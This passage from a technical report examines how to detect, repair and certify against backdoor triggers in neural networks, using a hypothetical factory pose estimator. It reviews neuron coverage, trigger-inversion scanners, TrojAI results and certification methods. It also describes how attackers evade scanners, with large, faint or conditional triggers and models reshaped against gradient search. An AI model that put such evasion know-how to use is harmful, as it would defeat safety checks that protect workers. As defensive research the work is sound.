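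Harel-Canada and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether images that produce higher neuron coverage are more likely to fool a network. They took two standard methods for generating adversarial examples and added a reward for spreading activation more evenly over a layer, which raises coverage. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. For each network and method, they calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, using four different activation thresholds to measure coverage. Of the 64 correlations, two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. The average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% without the reward to 35% with the strongest reward.

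Part of that decline follows from the design, because a search with two goals will usually do worse on either of them than a search with one. But this doesn't explain some of the ways the test images got worse. In one suite of digits with about 40% more coverage, the network labelled 45% of the images as 8, the digit that already activated the most neurons. When Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the two older coverage-guided tools, many of the driving scenes came out completely white but were still paired with the original steering angle. They say that neuron coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, though not useless. A tool designed to raise coverage will therefore tend to produce noise and overexposed frames, and there is no reason to expect these to include a backdoor trigger such as a badge.

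*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examined whether retraining a network on coverage-guided tests improves it. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), model quality didn't rise with coverage. None of these critics planted a trigger, so their findings concern accidental weaknesses. But the findings undermine the general claim that more coverage means better testing, which a backdoor argument based on coverage would need.

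Researchers have since designed measures that avoid arbitrary thresholds. The best known, Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, uses the spread of the activations in each layer and the way they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*", show that it lacks a basic property of coverage, which is that adding a test should never lower the figure. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance:

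$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(o - \mathbb{E}[o])^2\big]$$

where $o$ is the activation. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set has examined more. The designers of NLC proposed updating the figure only when it rises, but then the order matters. Starting with the ±5 tests gives 25 and then 62.5, while starting with the ±10 tests gives 100 and ignores the others. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone. NLC also has no maximum, so no value of it could tell a tester to stop. A supplier and an assessor with the same estimator and the same images could report different figures, which is a serious defect in evidence for a safety case. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, still lists the connection between structural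 coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

### Which neurons does a trigger change?

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) examined individual neurons, rather than a total, in an agent trained by trial and error to reach a goal in a simple grid world. Some neurons had clearly different activations when the trigger was in view than when the goal was, while others looked the same in both situations. The trigger blended in with its normal surroundings, which makes this result more relevant to a badge than the white-square result is. But the comparison again depended on knowing which scenes contained the trigger.

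*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) ranks neurons by how much a known trigger changes them, then checks how many of the most affected neurons each defence method finds. It calls this overlap "TAC coverage", which is unrelated to test coverage. An existing method, RNP, found many of these neurons on small photographs and traffic signs but few on TinyImageNet, a more varied collection. The paper's own method did well on all three. A defence that works on traffic signs can therefore miss the relevant neurons on more varied images, which factory footage more closely resembles.

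A trigger may also affect a combination of neurons without driving any of them to an unusual value. Pei and colleagues give the example of one neuron that detects noses and another that detects red. Ordinary photographs activate each of them, but hardly any contain a red nose. Measuring coverage of neuron combinations, as Ma and colleagues proposed, would show whether the tests include this case, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion groups of four to check.

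### Coverage in the robot cell

Suppose, for illustration, that the factory's estimator has 10,000 neurons. The factory runs it on 5,000 of its own images without a badge and records each neuron's highest activation. It then runs the estimator on the supplier's 20,000 training images, 200 of which show the badge. Both sets of images come from the same cameras.

Strong neuron activation coverage would be almost useless for detecting a backdoor here. For any neuron, the highest value among all 25,000 images is four times as likely to come from the larger batch as from the smaller one, so about 80% of neurons would exceed the maximum recorded on the smaller batch even without any poisoning.

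The counts for each neuron are more promising. An ordinary neuron would exceed its usual maximum on about four of the 20,000 images. The chance that it does so on 50 or more is roughly 0.8⁵⁰, or one in 70,000. Among 10,000 neurons, the factory should therefore expect fewer than one to reach that count by chance. If the badge drives a neuron past its usual maximum on even a quarter of the 200 poisoned images, that neuron will stand out. An engineer who opens those 50 images will see the same badge in each, even without knowing beforehand what to look for.

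Whether neuron coverage reveals a backdoor depends on conditions that an attacker or bad luck can break. If the supplier used different cameras or lighting, hundreds of neurons will exceed their maxima for harmless reasons. The badge may only increase the activation of neurons that already respond to logos, and an attacker who controls the training could train the model to produce more ordinary activations on triggered images. The factory's 5,000 images also have to be free of the badge, which is a problem if the badge is standard issue.

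In a safety case, neuron coverage belongs with the evidence that the tests were varied. *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks*, from the German research institute fortiss, includes a simplified diagram of where evidence from such tools could fit in a safety argument. Any gap in coverage is worth recording, along with the images added to close it. A high percentage should not count towards the claim that the estimator contains no trigger, because a clean estimator and a backdoored one could both reach 100% neuron coverage on the same badge-free images. The toolbox's monitor, which checks whether an on/off pattern of neurons appeared in training, has the same problem as the ranges, since the patterns for the 200 badge images would be on its list of familiar ones.

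If the factory does compare the counts, the safety case should state which images the ranges came from, who took them, and how many neurons the engineers investigated. It should also include a trial of the method on a copy of the estimator in which the factory has planted a backdoor. Without that trial, nobody knows whether an empty result means that the model is clean or that the method cannot detect the badge.

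## Can a trained model be searched for hidden triggers?

An engineer can search for an unknown trigger with a program that starts from clean images, changes some of their pixels, and keeps the changes that push the model towards a particular wrong answer. This method, called trigger inversion, needs the finished model and some clean images but not the training data, so it suits a factory that bought or downloaded its estimator.

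### Working backwards from the wrong answer

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, set the pattern for most later scanners. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, compared it with a scanner of their own and described how it works on a model that sorts images into classes:

1. Pick a class, such as "speed limit", and assume that it is the attacker's target.
2. Lay a pattern $p$ over clean images of every kind. A mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
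3. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the mask and the pattern until the model puts all the images in the chosen class. A penalty on the size of the mask keeps the change small.
4. Repeat this for every class and compare the sizes of the masks.

For a class $y$, the program solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1, \qquad x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

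where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error relative to class $y$, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an honest model, making every sign look like a speed-limit sign means covering much of the image. In a backdoored model, the attacker has already taught the network a shortcut, so a yellow square may be enough.

Some classes are easier to imitate than others, so the program needs a rule for "unusually small". It takes the median of the mask sizes and the median distance from that median (the median absolute deviation, or MAD). With $s_y$ as the mask size for class $y$, the anomaly index is

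$$A_y = \frac{|s_y - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has seven classes with invented mask sizes of 90, 70, 110, 84, 96, 104 and 30 pixels. The median is 90 and the MAD is 14, so the index of the smallest mask is 60 / 20.8, or 2.9. If the attacker had used a bigger trigger that needed a mask of 62 pixels, the index would be 1.3, and the model would pass.

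### Large and faint triggers

Huang and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes. They planted square triggers of five sizes, using two patterns in two corners of the image, and ran Neural Cleanse on each model:

| Trigger size in pixels | Neural Cleanse anomaly index | Models in which it flagged the true target |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 2.43 to 2.82 | 4 of 4 |
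| 8 × 8 | 2.59 to 2.97 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 × 10 | 2.11 to 2.88 | 4 of 4 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.77 to 2.44 | 1 of 4 |
| 14 × 14 | 1.42 to 1.89 | 0 of 4 |

Two of the models with a 12-pixel trigger raised an alarm, but for the wrong classes. One of the 14-pixel triggers gave an index of 1.42, the same as a clean model. Developers usually shrink these images to 32 by 32 pixels, where the largest trigger covers about a fifth of the picture. A trigger that large would be conspicuous on a real sign, but a badge on a worker close to the camera or a patch of mud on the road could easily fill as much of the picture.

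Neural Cleanse also missed a faint trigger that covered the whole image, with an index of 1.44. Huang and colleagues' scanner calculates which pixels most influence each class, instead of reconstructing the trigger. It looks for a class whose influential pixels form a compact patch that stays in the same place from image to image. The scanner flagged the right class in all 20 models of the size experiment, but its index for the faint trigger was 2.24, not far above the threshold. Their comparison is useful for showing where Neural Cleanse fails, but it tests only one model per setting and comes from the designers of a competing method.

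### What the TrojAI programme found

From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid several teams to build scanners, and NIST helped test them on models the teams had not seen. In their report on the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

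They measure scanners by AUC, the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect scanner scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5. These are the results of trigger inversion on image models:

| Test round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Classification, August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
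| Classification, December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Classification, February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | – | – |

These figures come from rounds in which inversion gave acceptable results, so a buyer should probably expect worse figures for a new kind of model.

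AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on where the user sets the threshold. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an AUC of 0.93 finds about 67% of backdoored models at a 5% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 0.96 finds about 80%.

A scanner's probabilities can also be badly wrong. The programme also scored scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a scanner that answered "50%" for every model would score 0.69. In August 2020, the Indiana scanner ranked the models better than chance but scored 6.19, so taking its probabilities literally would have been far worse than ignoring them.

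The testers also ran the scanners from each of three consecutive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Some scanners that did well in December 2020 did poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's team improved, and some of its February 2021 entries worked well on two of the rounds and reasonably on the third. Several scanners did better on the practice models than on the hidden ones, a sign that their builders had tuned them to the practice set. All of these models were image classifiers, so they differed much less from round to round than a traffic-sign classifier differs from a human pose estimator.

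Reese and colleagues describe several reasons why a scanner can fail:

- **Conditional triggers.** A trigger may work on only one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour. For 43 sign classes, a search for triggers that turn one class into another has to consider 1,806 pairs instead of 43 targets.
- **Triggers without a place.** A colour filter over the whole image defeats scanners that look for a compact patch. The brightness gradient that Gulyás planted in head-pose models is of this type.
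- **Natural triggers.** A clean model can contain shortcuts that nobody planted, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and a scanner may report them as backdoors. Comparing the suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between the two classes raised the accuracy of one older scanner by 17% to 41%.
- **Attackers who know the method.** Inversion follows gradients, which show how the answer changes when a pixel changes slightly. One of the programme's teams showed that an attacker can reshape the model around the trigger so that gradient-based searches miss it, while the trigger keeps working.

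A natural trigger is only partly a false alarm, because if a small patch makes the cell's estimator misplace a worker by a metre, the factory needs to know, whether or not someone planted the trigger. Inversion also gives engineers a pattern they can print and hold in front of the camera.

Weight analysis, the programme's other main approach, does not produce a candidate trigger that could be printed and tested. It looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. For example, the final-layer weights for the attacker's class often have an unusually large sum. The method is fast, but setting a good threshold requires many clean and backdoored models of the same kind as the suspect, and the oddities are weaker in large networks. A factory checking a pose estimator would first have to train a collection of pose estimators, and it could not use the sum check because a pose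 estimator has no weights for an attacker's class.

### Scanning an object detector

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a class, so the search involves more choices, namely which object to attack, which class to turn it into and where to put the trigger. In one round, TrojAI gave scanners ten minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse and similar methods needed about 50 hours on average.

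ODSCAN, the Purdue team's scanner for object detectors, narrows the search in stages. It uses a few clean images to choose the pairs of classes most likely to be involved. It then places a trial trigger near the chosen object, optimises it for a few steps against all the boxes at once, and continues only with the boxes whose predictions have moved most towards the target class. It also restricts the trigger to polygons, assuming that an attack on real objects will probably use a patch. The scan took a few hundred seconds per model.

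Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN correctly classified an average of 94% of 594 models, 290 of them backdoored, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. Restricting the search to polygons is a sensible way to save time, but attackers who know about the restriction can avoid polygonal triggers. The gap between clean and backdoored models is also narrow. Some patches happen to fool clean detectors more than half the time, while the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructs from backdoored models often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the detector is in each false box.

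### Why pose breaks the method

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger class by class, so it cannot be applied directly to a pose estimator, which has no classes. One could divide the possible outputs into small cells and treat each as a class. A head pose with three angles, each covering 180 degrees in 5-degree steps, would have 46,656 classes. Neural Cleanse took 557 seconds for 43 traffic sign classes, or about 13 seconds per class. At that speed, the head-pose search would take a week, or 2.4 years with 1-degree steps. Searching every cell would be infeasible for a human pose estimator with 17 joints in three dimensions, which outputs 51 numbers.

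Classifiers and gaze estimators also differ internally. A classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so a few neurons that respond to the trigger can push one class above the rest, whatever the other neurons do. A gaze estimator adds up contributions from all the neurons in its last hidden layer. *SecureGaze* therefore argues that scanners that look for a few compromised neurons will fail on gaze estimators.

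Its experiments support the argument. The researchers adapted Neural Cleanse to gaze by including the target direction in the search. On two gaze datasets, its AUC over four kinds of attack was 0.385 and 0.419, worse than chance. For one attack it was 0.002, so the backdoored models almost always needed a larger change than the clean ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. A scanner based on the internal features of classifiers, adapted in the same way, scored 0.51 and 0.53.

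### How SecureGaze searches a continuous output

*SecureGaze* searches for a trigger without first identifying the attacker's target. If a trigger always produces the same gaze direction, adding it to many different faces should make the outputs nearly identical. The program can therefore look for a small change to the images that removes the variation in the outputs.

A second network generates the change, which lets the trigger differ from image to image. The objective has three parts:

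$$\min_\theta\ \frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \text{Var}_i\big[G_j(x'_i)\big] + \lambda_2\, r + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert_1$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights of the second network, $x_i$ is one of $N$ clean images, $x'_i$ is its changed version, and $G_j$ is the $j$-th of the estimator's $d$ outputs. The first part is the variation in the outputs, and the last part is the average size of the change to the images.

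The middle part, $r$, comes from the estimator's last layer, which calculates each output as

$$g_j = \lVert w_j \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha_j + b_j$$

where $h$ is the list of activations before the last layer, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are fixed weights, and $\alpha_j$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_j$. If the outputs barely vary, one would expect the angles to vary little too. In models with four kinds of backdoor, the variance of the angles on triggered images was 3% to 5% of the variance on clean images. The length of $h$ showed no such regularity, so the researchers used only the ratio of the angle variances as $r$. When they left $r$ out, the scanner flagged all 20 clean models.

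An early version of the search found no trigger because it obscured the eyes, which destroys the information a gaze estimator needs. The researchers therefore measured how sensitive the estimator is to each pixel and limited the changes to the most sensitive ones. The program flags a model as backdoored if the average change needed is below a threshold, which the researchers set two standard deviations below the average for ten clean models.

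The tests covered five kinds of attack on two datasets, with 20 backdoored models for each combination. The scanner found 199 of the 200 backdoored models. It also flagged 3 of 20 clean models on one dataset and 2 of 20 on the other, a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. With only 40 clean models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%. If the sizes of the changes followed a bell curve, as was assumed in setting the threshold, only about one clean model in 40 should have fallen below it.

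The 199 detections are also less varied than they look, because the scanner was tested on only ten combinations of attack and dataset. The 20 models for each combination had the same training images and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the images.

On two head-pose datasets, one of them the Pandora collection that Coster and Gulyás used, the scanner classified all 20 backdoored and all 20 clean models correctly after the researchers changed three settings, including the threshold. The choice of settings affects accuracy. In one gaze experiment, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 800 to 600 raised the number of falsely flagged clean models from 3 to 11 out of 20. A factory with a single estimator can't tell from that estimator alone which settings are right. It would have to train its own clean and backdoored estimators and adjust the scanner on those.

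The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the model so that the angles vary normally. A strong version of this attack cut the scanner's accuracy from 92.5% to 67.5%. If the same three clean models raised false alarms, the scanner found only 10 of the 20 backdoored ones. The researchers consider the attack ineffective because the outputs now missed the attacker's direction by 10.8 degrees on average, compared with 1.5 degrees before. But the outputs were still 12.8 degrees from where the person was looking, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants a driver monitor to be wrong.

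### The badge would still pass

*SecureGaze* assumes that the trigger always produces one fixed output, but the badge adds one metre to each worker's true distance. Workers at 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0 metres appear at 1.6, 2.0 and 3.0 metres, so the outputs vary exactly as much as before. A search for changes that remove this variation would find the badge only by chance. Guo and colleagues' attack on object poses has the same property because it shifts the true pose by a fixed amount.

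An engineer could start the search from the hazard instead, and look for the smallest change that makes the estimator report people at least half a metre farther away than it does on the unchanged image. This needs no list of targets, because the hazard analysis already identifies the dangerous errors. It would also cover triggers that the attacker can't control precisely. But clean estimators probably have accidental weak spots that produce the same error, so the factory would have to use its own clean estimators to determine how small a change is suspicious. The error rates of such a search are unknown.

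### Retraining instead of searching

A factory could skip the search and retrain every estimator it receives on its own clean images, hoping that any backdoor fades. Retraining on clean data weakened the backdoors that Gu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues planted but did not remove them. Guo and colleagues retrained a model with 5% poisoning on clean datasets of several sizes. The attack success rate did not fall, although the wrong poses moved away from the attacker's target.

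Retraining did much better in *SecureGaze*. The program adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, keeps the correct gaze labels, and trains the estimator for 300 steps on a mixture of these and ordinary images. On one dataset, retraining reduced the error of five backdoored models on triggered images from between 14 and 16 degrees to between 2.5 and 4.1 degrees. It also worked on a physical trigger. When four people wore a piece of white tape on their faces, the backdoored estimator reported that they were looking straight ahead. After retraining, it again followed their eyes to the corners of a screen.

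The training images probably explain most of the difference. Images that show the trigger with the correct label train the model directly against the planted rule, while retraining on clean images can disturb that rule only as a side effect of other weight changes. This explanation fits a test on one gaze model, in which retraining on clean images alone did worse than retraining with the reconstructed trigger.

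The measures also differ. Guo and colleagues count every badly wrong pose as a successful attack, so their success rate stays at 100% even if the attacker has lost all control over the pose. A paper that measured the distance to the attacker's intended pose could report the same outcome as a partial cure. The stricter measure is the right one for the robot cell, because a worker is in danger whenever the estimator places them too far away, whatever distance the attacker intended.

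TrojAI's testers score a repair by its fidelity, which for a backdoored model is

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and ACC the clean accuracy. Suppose a repair of the cell's estimator cuts the badge's success rate from 96% to 10% and lowers clean accuracy from 98% to 95%. The fidelity is 0.87, which sounds good. But with one badge wearer entering the cell each hour, the estimator would still miss someone about once every ten hours.

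Repairs can also damage models that had no backdoor. In one TrojAI test, a simple method that removes weights left clean models 51% accurate. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A retrained estimator is a new model, so the factory has to repeat its safety tests. A repair based on a reconstructed trigger also does nothing about a second trigger that the search missed.

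### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose a scanner finds nothing in the cell's estimator. How much this lowers the risk depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan, which nobody knows. For illustration, take 10,000 estimators, of which 1%, or 100, have a backdoor. The scanner detects 90% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 5% of clean models. It misses 10 backdoored estimators and passes 9,405 clean ones, so the risk for an estimator that passes is 10 in 9,415, or about 0.1%. In general,

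$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the scan, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The table keeps $p$ at 1% and $a$ at 5%:

| Detection rate | Risk after a clean scan | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11% | 15% |
| 67% (AUC of 0.93, under the bell-curve assumption) | 0.35% | 12% |
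| 20% (attacker has prepared for the scanner) | 0.84% | 3.9% |

If the attacker has prepared, the scan hardly changes the estimated risk. A factory can't tell which row applies to it. If half of all attackers prepare, the average detection rate is 55% and the risk after a clean scan is 0.48%, more than four times the figure in the top row.

Even if a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models, most of its alarms are false, because clean models are so much more common. On TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models had backdoors, the same scanner would be right in 95% of its alarms. A buyer who relies on the 95% figure may throw away a good estimator when the scanner flags it. It is better to respond to an alarm by printing the reconstructed trigger and testing it in the cell.

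A second scan with the same program adds almost no evidence. A different scanner would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but both are likely to miss a large, faint or conditional trigger. Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical search, though showing this would require a proof rather than testing.

For a safety case, the ratio $(1-d)/(1-a)$ is more useful than the final percentage because it doesn't depend on the guess of 1%. It is the factor by which a clean scan multiplies the odds of a backdoor, about 0.11 for the unprepared attacker and 0.84 for the prepared one. The factory can estimate the ratio from trials on planted backdoors, including some designed to evade the scanner.

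The cell's hazard analysis required the probability of a backdoor to be below about one in two million. Reducing it from 1% to that level by scanning alone would require a scanner that misses no more than one backdoor in 20,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that miss rate would take a test on about 61,000 backdoored models with no misses, whereas the ODSCAN evaluation had 290 models.

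## What can be proved about the absence of triggers?

Testing a scanner on planted backdoors can only estimate how many it misses. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee about a model's output on every member of a defined set, including those nobody has tested. Its value depends on what the set contains.

Most certificates for neural networks cover one image and its near neighbours. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, define them as

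$$C_f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = f(x)\ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_p \le \epsilon\big]$$

A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no image $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ changes the model's answer. It returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise. Distance can mean the largest change to any single pixel ($p = \infty$) or the square root of the summed squared changes ($p = 2$, written $\ell_2$). A sound certifier never returns 1 when such an image exists. Deciding exactly whether one exists is NP-complete, and no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. Certifiers for larger networks therefore use approximate bounds and fail to certify some images that are safe.

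The badge in the robot cell changes the pixels it covers too much for this kind of certificate to apply. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable. If the estimator reports about the same false distance for every slightly different version of a badge wearer's photograph, a certifier can certify that false distance.

### Every patch of a given size

A certificate can instead cover a family of triggers. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, consider every possible patch $S$ of a chosen size. Stamping it on an image $I$ gives

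$$I_S[i] = \begin{cases} S[i] & \text{if pixel } i \text{ lies under the patch} \\ I[i] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They try to show that no patch at any position makes the model give the attacker's answer on at least a fraction $\theta$ of the images.

One method checks random groups of $K$ images for a patch that works on every image in the group. A patch that works on a share $\theta$ of all images works on a whole group with probability of about $\theta^K$, so if one exists, at most $1 - \theta^K$ of the groups can be free of such a patch. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, the limit is 41%. If a program proves that more than 41% of groups are free of such a patch, no patch with a 90% success rate exists.

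To check a group of images, the program works out, for every position of the patch, what pixel values the patch would need to fool the network on each image. It passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. If the requirements for the images contradict each other at every position, the group passes. The result is partly statistical because the groups are chosen at random, and Pham and Sun set the test's error rates at 1%.

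Their worked example is a digit classifier with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. With 0 as the attacker's target, the test stopped after 95 groups, all of which must have passed under their stopping rule. With 2 as the target, it stopped after 188 groups, and the rule implies that about 133 of them passed. For a trigger that works only half the time, which would still be dangerous in the robot cell, more than 97% of the groups would have to pass.

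Pham and Sun verified most of their clean networks and reconstructed triggers from backdoored ones. They also found natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in some honestly trained networks, and these triggers had a reasonably high success rate.

This kind of proof would cover a backdoor that responds to the badge anywhere in the picture, because that backdoor also responds when the badge is always in the same place. It would not cover a badge that works only on a worker's chest, because the badge's position changes from image to image. It would also not cover patches larger than the chosen size, gestures, or the brightness gradient that Gulyás used. The estimator would also have to be small enough to analyse, and a practical pose estimator has millions of weights.

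### A limited number of poisoned images

If the certificate limits what the attacker did to the training data, the trigger can have any form. Let $f_D$ be the model trained on dataset $D$. The guarantee for an input $x$ is

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for all } D' \text{ that differ from } D \text{ in at most } r \text{ examples}$$

If an attacker altered no more than $r$ examples, the model gives the same answer it would have given with the clean data, even if $x$ shows a badge, a gesture or a strange light.

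One way to get such a guarantee, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lists among earlier defences, is to split the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. If the models vote and the winning answer has $n_1$ votes against $n_2$ for the runner-up, $r$ poisoned examples can't change the result as long as

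$$n_1 - n_2 > 2r$$

because each spoiled model takes at most one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. For a pose, the factory could use the median of the models' outputs, which stays within the range of the honest outputs as long as fewer than half the models are spoiled.

The robot cell has 200 poisoned images, so the factory would need at least 401 models. Each would train on about 50 of the 20,000 images, too few for a useful estimator. With 2 million images and the same 200 poisoned ones, each model would train on about 5,000.

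Larger datasets help only if the number of poisoned images an attacker needs doesn't grow with them. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this number stays nearly constant. The results of Zhang, Fan and colleagues on human pose fit this, since 100 images were enough in datasets of about 20,000 and about 125,000. But a larger collection also gives an attacker more places to insert images, and the factory never knows how many are poisoned. If it certifies against 200 and the attacker poisoned 300, the guarantee no longer applies.

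The proof doesn't apply if the factory starts from a downloaded network, because all its models would then share the same initial weights, which may already contain a backdoor. It also doesn't cover changes to the weights after training.

Researchers are extending these guarantees in several directions:

- Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random subsets of the data and add random noise to the images and labels. This lets them limit the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to images and labels, and the change to the test image in one certificate. The badge attack moves labels by a whole metre, so the noise needed to hide such a change would probably ruin an estimator that has to be accurate to 5 centimetres.
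- *Exact Certification* claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for ordinary training, which would spare developers from splitting the data or adding noise. Exact analysis is already expensive for a finished network, so its use will probably be limited to small models.
- *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning together with unlearning (removing the influence of chosen examples) and differential privacy (limiting the influence of any single example). All three depend on how far a model can move when some of its training data change.
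- *RPP* (2026) certifies the detection of poisoned examples in a dataset before training. It suits a factory that has the supplier's images.

### A backdoor detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presented the first backdoor detector with a guarantee. Like the heuristic scanners, it inspects a finished classifier, but it is also certain to raise an alarm when a stated condition holds.

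The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records how often the model returns each class. A clean model still assigns most noisy images to their original class, so no class receives a large share of the answers. In a backdoored model, a noisy image is sometimes close to a triggered one, so the model also assigns images from all the other classes to the attacker's class. The detector compares the largest share with the shares from up to 100 clean models that the defender trains on a small clean dataset.

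It is certain to raise an alarm if

$$\Delta < \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(1 - s) - \Phi^{-1}(1 - \pi)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest $\ell_2$ distance between an image and its triggered version, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $s$ is the alarm threshold obtained from the clean models. The trigger's robustness, $\pi$, is the lowest probability, over the images used, that the model still assigns a triggered image to the attacker's class after noise is added. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A trigger is easier to certify if it is small and survives noise well.

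With $\sigma = 1.15$, the value Xiang and colleagues used for traffic signs, and invented values of $s = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.95$, the condition becomes $\Delta < 2.5$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing two colour pixels from black to white already gives $\Delta = 2.45$.

To evaluate the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues planted 50 random triggers per dataset, each with an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.75, which is smaller than the change from turning one pixel from black to white. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, a trigger of that size changes each colour value by three or four of the 255 brightness levels. They also tested the kind of square patch that Gu and colleagues used.

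| Images | Faint trigger: certified | Faint trigger: detected | False alarms | Square patch: certified | Square patch: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98% | 100% | 0% | 15% | 90% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84% | 100% | 0% | 65% | 95% | 0% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 98% | 98% | 6% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Varied objects (TinyImageNet) | 40% | 72% | 10% | – | – | – |

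The detector caught every attack that met the certification condition, as expected. The figures for faint triggers are the best that Xiang and colleagues got across all their settings, and they kept only attacks that succeeded at least 90% of the time. A buyer who must choose the settings in advance should expect somewhat lower figures.

The patch results are more relevant to a vehicle or a robot, because someone can print a patch and stick it on a real object. The detector caught 90% of the patches on traffic signs, but the guarantee covered only 15%. The remaining detections have no guarantee, like those of an ordinary scanner.

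The settings in the table also weaken the limit on false alarms, because Xiang and colleagues discarded the highest 20% of the values from the clean models as outliers to catch more backdoors. By their formula, this raises the limit on the false-alarm rate from 5% to 24% when there are many clean models. The 25% on everyday objects is 5 false alarms among 20 clean models.

The guarantee assumes a classifier with one trigger and one target class, so it doesn't apply to a pose estimator. For a traffic-sign classifier, if the detector raises no alarm, there is no single-target trigger that satisfies the inequality. In practice, this rules out small triggers that still work under noise.

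### Proofs about a runway network

Pose estimators can be verified, but so far only against tiny changes to the image. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues from Imperial College London and Boeing, analyses a Boeing network that marks 16 points on a runway for a pose solver, as in the design that Bruvik and colleagues studied. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million weights, and takes images reduced to 112 by 112 pixels. For each of 20 images, the researchers tried to prove that all 16 points stay exactly where they are when the image changes slightly, allowing three hours per proof.

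| Largest change (pixel scale from 0 to 1) | Proved stable | Found unstable | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the whole image, 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness of the whole image, 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
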